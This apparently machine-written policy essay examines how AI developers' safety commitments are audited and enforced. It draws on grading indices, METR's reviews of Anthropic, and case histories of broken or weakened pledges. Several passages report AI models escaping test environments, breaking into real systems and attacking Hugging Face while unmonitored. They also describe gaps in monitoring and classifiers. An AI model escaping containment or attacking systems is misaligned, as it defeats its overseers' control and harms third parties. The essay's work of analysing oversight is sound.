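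INPO's use of peer inspectors would be difficult for an AI body to copy. King and Lenox note that regulation reduced competition between nuclear utilities, which could therefore lend one another staff and share what they learned. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see research that is very valuable to her employer. Competition is already complicating INPO's work with new reactor companies, and Gallier reports that it is negotiating nondisclosure agreements with some that want to protect their designs. An AI body would need permanent inspectors with no stake in a rival, and it would have to pay them enough to compete with the developers for staff. INPO matches industry salaries for this reason.

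Developers can also leave voluntary bodies, and so far nothing comparable to nuclear insurance stops them. Large customers could put pressure on developers, as manufacturers did on chemical distributors, by refusing to buy from any that failed an inspection. The cloud companies that supply computing power have even more leverage, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon build their own models and have invested in other developers, so they would be enforcing rules against themselves or their own investments. A legal duty to belong, like the one brokers have, would be more reliable.

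Whether to keep grades secret would be another difficult choice. INPO keeps its grades from the public, which probably makes plant staff more willing to admit problems, though it reports serious ones to the NRC. But frontier developers made their safety commitments to the public, and if grades were confidential, the public couldn't judge whether developers had kept them. One compromise would be to keep the details of minor lapses private but publish each developer's overall level, as the NRC does with its columns. The Peach Bottom plant closed only after someone told an authority that could close it, so serious findings would go to the government at once.

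## Audits of whether AI companies kept their commitments

Researchers who check whether frontier AI developers kept their safety commitments rarely get access to the company, so most of them rely on what it publishes. By comparison, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends about twenty people to inspect a nuclear plant. Published documents are better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do, so audits based on them may miss breaches, and a breach can't be punished until someone detects it.

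### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check of the 2023 White House commitments. It covers all 16 companies that signed them, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The study used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

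Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people awarding the same share of points at random would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments. Given this much initial disagreement between careful readers, a company facing a penalty could dispute many of the verdicts.

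The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. OpenAI and Anthropic differed by a single question, so their order means little. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Some of those ten largely don't develop their own models, so promises about protecting model weights or testing new models don't fit them well.

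Companies scored highest on their commitment to mark AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92.2%. Many received these points because they make no image or audio models. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. The paper gives their average score as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% fits its other figures. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none of the other five earned all three points, so the average could be at most 20.8% (10 of 48 points). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each. If Amazon and Google earned one each, the average is 16.7% (8 of 48 points).

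A zero may mean that a company broke its promise to secure its model weights or that it kept the promise in secret, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. A broken promise would be alarming, because nobody can recall stolen weights. But companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their defences against theft, and they never promised to publish them. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required disclosure. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three security questions, so the others could probably reveal more without helping a thief.

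### When the promise itself is weak

High scores can mislead too. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment didn't define what protecting children involves. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which a company selling a product would do anyway.

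Safety frameworks should be easier to audit because they are longer and more specific. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, and more than half of these frameworks had appeared that year. They vary in scope and detail.

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, measured how much companies commit to in their frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

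Companies fell short partly because the standard is demanding, as nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development.

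A low score from SaferAI is not evidence of a breach, because a company that scored 34% may have kept every commitment it made, and one that scored 8% may have made very few. A developer that changed "we will pause" to "we may consider pausing" would lose marks with SaferAI, but the change would also make it much harder for a compliance audit to find a breach. An enforcer therefore has to track changes in wording as well as conduct. Stelling and colleagues found wording changes difficult to track where companies revised their frameworks without listing the changes and the reasons for them.

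### What METR learned from unpublished material

Outsiders cannot see some failures because the company itself hasn't noticed them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months without its knowledge. Outsiders could not have found the gap by reading the company's earlier publications.

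Preparing material for an outside reviewer can reveal problems. When Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR in August came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case.

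METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments with access to unpublished material. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, in which METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

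The October review dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

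The unpublished material therefore changed the reasons for the verdict but not the verdict itself. This matters for enforcement because if a model is safe because it isn't very capable, the next model may not be safe. Weak monitoring is a precursor breach that an enforcer would want to correct before then.

METR had much more access for its next assessment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers, although METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of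 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An enforcer who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that they had.

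Even with this access, METR could not settle the matter. Most of its team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. With evidence like that, a regulator could reasonably order more tests but would struggle to defend a large fine. Cotra (2026) argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

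Readers also have to take much of METR's work on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and point out where redactions mattered. But a rival, a court or another auditor could not check how METR had reached those conclusions.

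The terms have been improving. Anthropic could have vetoed the October misalignment review, though it redacted nothing. That same month, it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and it had no veto over what they published, according to Akinai Kanehiro's Japanese-language *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

Anthropic still decides whether to grant this access. If METR's findings led directly to penalties, a developer would have good reason to share less or choose a more lenient auditor, and developers that had never invited an auditor would have avoided the risk. An auditor whose findings could trigger sanctions would need something like FINRA's power to punish companies that refuse access, because voluntary access may last only while it does the company little harm.

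### Do bad grades change behaviour?

Publishing a company's score can itself be a sanction if the company cares about the score. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. The Future of Life Institute's index offers the best opportunity to test this, because the institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has graded many of the same companies repeatedly.

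The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. A C+ starts at 2.3 points, a D+ at 1.3 and a D- at 0.7.

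| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the five companies graded D or worse in the winter, only Meta improved. Alibaba Cloud's grade stayed the same, and the other three companies' grades fell. Meta reached a D+ by only 0.02 points, and OpenAI lost its C+ by the same margin. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade could change even if its conduct did not.

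Meta is the best candidate for a company that improved because of bad grades. It failed the Future of Life Institute's first assessment in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. By 2026 it had published a more detailed safety framework. But the institute notes that Meta and four other developers published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the law, rather than the grade, may have prompted Meta's change. xAI also updated its framework in this period, but its grade fell.

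Weakening a commitment had little effect on a company's grade in the index. In February 2026, between the two editions, Anthropic withdrew its original promise to pause. The reviewers criticised this and the institute urged the company to reverse it, but Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place. Because an overall grade combines many things, good work on transparency can make up for a retreat on stopping dangerous development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened pledges, and this publicity probably damaged the companies' reputations more than the difference between a C and a C+. An enforcer would learn more from a dated list of individual breaches and changes than from an average.

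Grading may have had a clearer effect on disclosure. Five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition, as Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so it is among the easiest ways to raise a grade. Still, the answers gave the public new information about matters such as whistleblower protections, which outsiders can't easily learn about otherwise.

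None of this evidence can establish that the grades changed what companies did. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside Responsible Care with those outside it, but the institute grades nearly all the leading developers, so there is no similar ungraded group to compare them with. The institute could create a comparison by publishing a random half of its recommendations to each company and holding back the rest until the next edition. If companies then acted on more of the published recommendations than the unpublished ones, publicity would be the likely reason.

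## What followed when commitments were missed or weakened

Dated case histories show better than grades what happens after a company breaks a particular promise, although they can't prove that criticism caused what came next. In six cases between 2023 and 2026, the main immediate penalty was damage to the company's reputation. Journalists and watchdogs criticised the company, lawmakers wrote to it, or its researchers resigned.

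### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", its term for keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

The promise had at least two readings. OpenAI could have given the team a fifth of its 2023 capacity in each of the four years, or a fifth of one year's capacity spread over all four, which is 5% a year. On either reading, the team's share would shrink as OpenAI's capacity grew. If capacity rose tenfold, a fifth of the original amount would be 2% of the total.

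Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team's allocation had never come close to the promised 20%. Outsiders could not have measured the allocation, so the public learned of it only through insiders.

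OpenAI lost two of its best-known safety researchers, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that Leike was right about how much remained to be done. In July five US senators wrote to ask the company whether it would honour the pledge. On 1 August Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and presented this as the promise from the year before.

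Altman's version of the pledge covers more computing power, because it isn't limited to what OpenAI had in 2023. It also covers a much wider range of work. Testing a chatbot before launch could count as a safety effort, whereas the original pledge was for research on controlling superhuman systems. Altman gave no figures for what the company had spent. He answered the senators' letter publicly, but the promise he described was probably easier to keep than the original, and the team meant to benefit no longer existed.

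### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised the White House to publish a report on every significant new model, and had also signed the Seoul commitments. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. TechCrunch reported the omission in early April. Google said the release was "experimental" and a card would follow.

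The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long, and several experts complained that it left out important safety results. More detailed information took over a month to appear. The White House text sets no deadline, so Google could argue that the card wasn't late. But calling a model experimental doesn't make it safer for the public, who were already using this one.

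Political pressure came months later. PauseAI, a campaign group, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in the summer. In late August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed the group's open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to commit to a timetable for its safety reports. Google replied that it was keeping its promises. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute only after releasing it.

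Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro when it released the model that November, as the critics had wanted. The criticism may have helped, but Google also had another reason to publish on time, because European legal duties for developers of general-purpose models had taken effect in August.

### xAI's missed deadline

Elon Musk's company xAI had also signed the Seoul text, under which signatories were to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025. On 10 February xAI published a draft and said it would release a revised version within three months. The draft applied only to models that the company was not yet developing.

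xAI missed its 10 May deadline to publish a new version. The Midas Project pointed this out, and TechCrunch reported it a few days after the deadline. A dated promise to publish is about the easiest kind to check, since the watchdog needed no access to the company. xAI gave no public explanation. In July it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. This was the closest these cases came to the peer pressure among nuclear operators, although the critics were individual researchers, not chief executives.

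xAI's finished framework bears the date 20 August, 102 days after the deadline, and a model card for Grok 4 appeared at about the same time. The criticism may have hurried xAI along, but so may the European rules. Publishing it did not protect xAI from a lower grade in the Future of Life Institute's next index.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's December 2023 framework allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower. These limits applied whatever other companies did.

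The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework added a clause that lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI listed the change among the main revisions in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed. The framework also requires OpenAI to share information supporting any claim that it remains more protective than the rival.

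The press reported the clause, but OpenAI's reputation seems to have suffered little. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, replied that automation had let it strike "a good balance". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that the company had left another change off its list. OpenAI would no longer generally require safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose. Under a footnote in the new framework, versions derived from a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

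OpenAI justified the clause by arguing that a rival's unsafe model could raise the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. The argument has some merit, because if anyone can download a model that helps people build weapons, ChatGPT's refusal to help protects fewer people. But a second unsafe model can still add to the danger if it is, for instance, cheaper or easier to use. OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has risen meaningfully. The duty to stay more protective than the rival also sets no minimum, because almost any safeguard would satisfy it if the rival had none.

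OpenAI kept the clause despite the criticism. Its announcements about GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 did not rely on the clause, even though added security delayed the model, so the weakened wording had no visible effect on that release.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 change went further because it removed a promise to stop. The table compares the old and new policies based on GovAI's analysis.

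| Subject | Before 24 February 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | A commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable | A promise to "strive to advance" recommendations for the whole industry, with a duty to delay only in narrower circumstances |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | A requirement at a later safety level | A recommendation for the industry |
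| Automated research | A threshold at the level of an entry-level remote researcher, beyond which Anthropic had to argue that it had made the risk acceptable | A threshold at the level of compressing two years of past AI progress into one, with that argument only recommended |
| Later safety levels | Binding, though mostly undefined | Replaced by a public roadmap of nonbinding goals |
| Risk reporting | Reports on individual models | An overall Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |

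The old promise was not absolute. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception considerably. If a rival had developed a model that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own protections and would then press the US government to regulate. In one respect this was looser than OpenAI's clause, which applies only once OpenAI has confirmed that a rival has developed or released such a model. The exception was in a footnote, and GovAI faults Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise was firmer than it was.

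Anthropic announced the change itself. It lost trust among people who had taken the pause promise as binding and received critical press coverage, and the Future of Life Institute asked it to reverse the change. GovAI's researchers reacted badly at first but came to a more favourable view, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

Anthropic mainly argued that a developer that paused alone would lose its place to less careful rivals. Its announcement gave three further reasons for changing its approach, including the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long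 laboratory trial that it supported gave an ambiguous result, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic's next reason was that no single company could provide some of the required protections. The research organisation RAND had judged that security capable of stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. As its last reason, Anthropic wrote that government action had been slow and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. It could have kept its old structure by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of its own policy.

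GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold. Penalties that depend on a company's own ratings create the same problem.

The best reply is that a company that pauses, and so stops earning money from its best model, gives governments strong evidence that it believes its own warnings. GovAI points out that a Risk Report that finds the danger unacceptable and then explains why the company is going ahead will not get the same reaction. GovAI also worries that other companies will weaken their commitments as Anthropic did, but without adopting the new reports. And if no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for rules that bind everyone.

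Anthropic's reasoning is persuasive against an unconditional promise to pause, but less so against a conditional one. It could have promised to stop whenever an outside body confirmed that named rivals had stopped. The new policy makes a weaker commitment, to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective protections if the cost is comparable. That does not commit Anthropic to joining a rival's pause, which mattered within six months.

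### From the new policy to the November delay

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced it was pausing some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted the reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

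OpenAI, which still had a written duty to halt, had slowed down, while Anthropic, which had removed its duty, had not. The wording of their policies doesn't fully explain this, because their circumstances also differed. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, and OpenAI had a model near its highest threshold. In Anthropic's incidents, staff had accidentally given the models internet access during testing. Still, the change in Anthropic's policy affected what critics could argue about. Under the old policy, they could have asked whether its safeguards were good enough to avoid a promised pause, but under the new one they could mostly dispute only the contents of a report.

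Anthropic then slowed down anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued, which limits what the delay can achieve. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

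A developer can evidently stop a large project without having promised to. But Anthropic chose the length of this delay, and an outsider who thought six weeks too short couldn't accuse it of breaking a promise. The delay also came nine months after the criticism of the February policy, so it's hard to attribute it to the critics. More recent pressure came from inside the industry in July, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

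### What OpenAI did at the Critical threshold

A Critical rating required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and then to keep them in place as development continued. The company had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model received that rating.

Some critics thought OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold by July 2026, when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. In Fortune that month, Nolan (2026) quoted Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who argued that the agents had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Johnston admitted that the point was disputable. One version of the threshold requires attacks "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about whether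 the models were Critical, and promised a technical report instead.

The attack also revived the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February OpenAI had told critics that it didn't owe the extra safeguards against misbehaviour because that model couldn't operate independently for long. The agents in the July attack ran for days. OpenAI had been monitoring its riskiest training runs and internal uses. But even after the February complaint, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what it could do, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

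OpenAI moved much faster with Astra, which was not involved in the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer |
| 7 August | Said that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused any work on the model that fell short of new security controls |
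| 18 August | Announced that it would revise the framework, with many Astra tasks still paused |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyber functions limited to selected testers |

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. According to its account of 1 September, the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack seems to have contributed more to that pause than the possible rating did. The possible rating led to the narrower pause on 7 August. OpenAI can argue that this was enough, because the duty to halt ends once it has specified adequate safeguards, and it announced stricter controls on the same day as the possible rating. On that reading, the promised halt could end immediately. A stricter reading would require all development to stop until OpenAI had written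 a Critical standard that outsiders could compare with its conduct. The text supports either reading, so it would be unfair to record this as a clear breach.

The expected update to the framework came too late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated from 2023, and OpenAI was still rewriting it when Astra reached the threshold. The company had called the update an expectation and not a commitment, so the delay broke no promise. But it meant that OpenAI was still working out its most important safeguards when the dangerous model existed.

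Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and made it compulsory for training and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a large, ongoing use of computing power, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models. Two years earlier, its alignment researchers had complained of struggling for computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes alignment tests that new versions had to pass before staff could use them, followed by a period of restricted use.

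Disclosure was also quick. OpenAI announced the possible rating the day after reaching that conclusion and published the system card on the day of release. Six days later it revised the card to explain that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. Google had taken 22 days to publish its first, much shorter card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Outside pressure came from several directions. Heidecke, by then head of safety systems, had recently left OpenAI, as had the head of ethics and two other senior staff who had worked on safety or the company's mission. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. In Washington, lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu, a California congressman. Helen Toner, a former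 OpenAI board member and a prominent critic of the company, called the pause a positive sign. If pausing improves a developer's reputation, that reward can supplement the penalties for continuing.

OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It makes it more likely that, if another model is left unmonitored, someone independent will notice before it attacks anyone.

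### What the criticism achieved

| Case | Reputational penalty | Outcome | Likely effect of criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2023 | Resignations, press reports, a letter from five senators | A broader restatement of the pledge, without figures | A public answer, but no proof of delivery |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Press reports, a protest, a letter from 60 UK parliamentarians | A short card after 22 days, more detail later, and a card on release day for Gemini 3 Pro | Probably faster disclosure, with help from the law |
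| xAI's framework, 2025 | Watchdog and press reports, complaints from rivals' researchers | A framework 102 days late | Possibly faster disclosure |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals, 2025 | Some press coverage and criticism from a former employee | The clause stayed | None visible |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Lost trust, critical coverage, a call for reversal | No restoration of the promise, but a voluntary delay in November | None visible on the wording, and unclear on the delay |
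| OpenAI's Astra, 2026 | Public accusations after the July attack, with departures and political pressure in the background | Partial pauses, more monitoring and a limited release | A contribution at most, since an attack had already happened |

Criticism worked best when critics wanted a document published. Google and xAI could satisfy them without delaying a model, and publishing required little of the companies and revealed few secrets. Criticism had much less effect when keeping a promise would have taken computing power or time from a developer. In both cases where a company weakened the wording of a commitment, it did not restore what it had removed. The largest change in conduct followed an attack on another company. A penalty that depends on such an attack comes too late to prevent irrecoverable harm.

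Employees may have more influence than these outcomes suggest. They learn of breaches that no watchdog can see, as the superalignment team did, and a developer can't easily replace its senior researchers. But each person can use resignation as a sanction only once, and a researcher who leaves loses the access that revealed the breach. The people most worried about safety are likely to leave first, so a company may face less pressure from its staff after each round of departures.

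Stricter promises seem to attract more criticism. Anthropic's withdrawal of a demanding promise led to a longer public argument than xAI's failure to produce a framework on time, although xAI also released its best model without a safety report. A developer that had promised nothing could have done what xAI did without missing any commitment. Six cases can't settle whether stricter promises attract more criticism, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also receive more attention than most of their competitors. The grades are evidence against it, since Anthropic kept the highest one after withdrawing its promise.

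Even so, a developer deciding what to promise next year has reason to be vague if reputation is the only penalty, because critics used its rivals' most specific commitments against them. A law requiring every frontier developer to make minimum commitments, with dates and measurable conditions, would reduce the advantage of vagueness. Critics could then hold the least forthcoming companies to the same minimum as the rest.

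## Exclusion from industry bodies

Journalists and watchdogs can do little to a developer beyond damaging its reputation. Fellow members of an industry body could withdraw shared information, a vote on standards or a certificate that customers want. By December 2026 the leading developers had one standing body and two joint declarations, and three of those developers were planning another body. No developer has publicly lost its place in any of these over a safety breach. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and by mid-September Google and Anthropic were designing the new body with OpenAI.

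### What the Frontier Model Forum could withhold

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) lists frontier safety and industry standards among its aims. The founders required members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and be willing to contribute to joint projects.

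The second condition could justify removing a company that neglected safety. But the founders' announcement included no procedure for suspending or expelling members and left governance to a later charter. There is no well-known case of the Forum disciplining a member. Members may still put some pressure on one another, for example through private reprimands that outsiders would not hear about.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. An expelled company would lose these warnings, its say in the Forum's technical guidance and some respectability. It could still compete, since xAI built Grok 4 without belonging to the Forum.

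Cutting an expelled developer off from the Forum's warnings might hurt the public more than the company. If another developer discovers a trick that gets past the safeguards of several models, users of the expelled developer's model need the fix as much as anyone else. The Forum would do better to suspend an offending developer's vote but keep sending it the warnings.

### The "morally binding" accord

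On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the two-page text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
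2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The audit promise is firmer than the one in the Seoul commitments, which let a company explain how, "if at all", outsiders checked its conduct. But each company finds its own auditor, and the auditor's reports go to the company's board. The auditor also judges whether the controls are "operating as intended" by the company, so a developer that planned to monitor only half of its risky training runs could pass by doing so. The certifiers of chemical plants may have had the same problem.

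None of the four layers requires a company to stop training or withhold a model. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories also announced no way of enforcing the accord. Trump called the accord morally binding and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that mislead consumers.

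The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. At those meetings they could compare audit results and press the worst performer to improve, as the chief executives of nuclear utilities do. This would require a further agreement, because the promise to meet covers only standards and best practices.

Supporters mostly defend the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that safety and innovation do not conflict. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions unanswered.

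Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. The second layer also depends on executives listening to their staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack.

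Critics can check whether a signatory to the accord has an outside auditor and an independent board committee, and a signatory without them would find that hard to explain. The threat of legislation behind the accord is weak. The signatories accept that it may "make sense" to turn these steps into law over time, but Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. The American greenhouse-gas scheme relied on a similarly vague threat.

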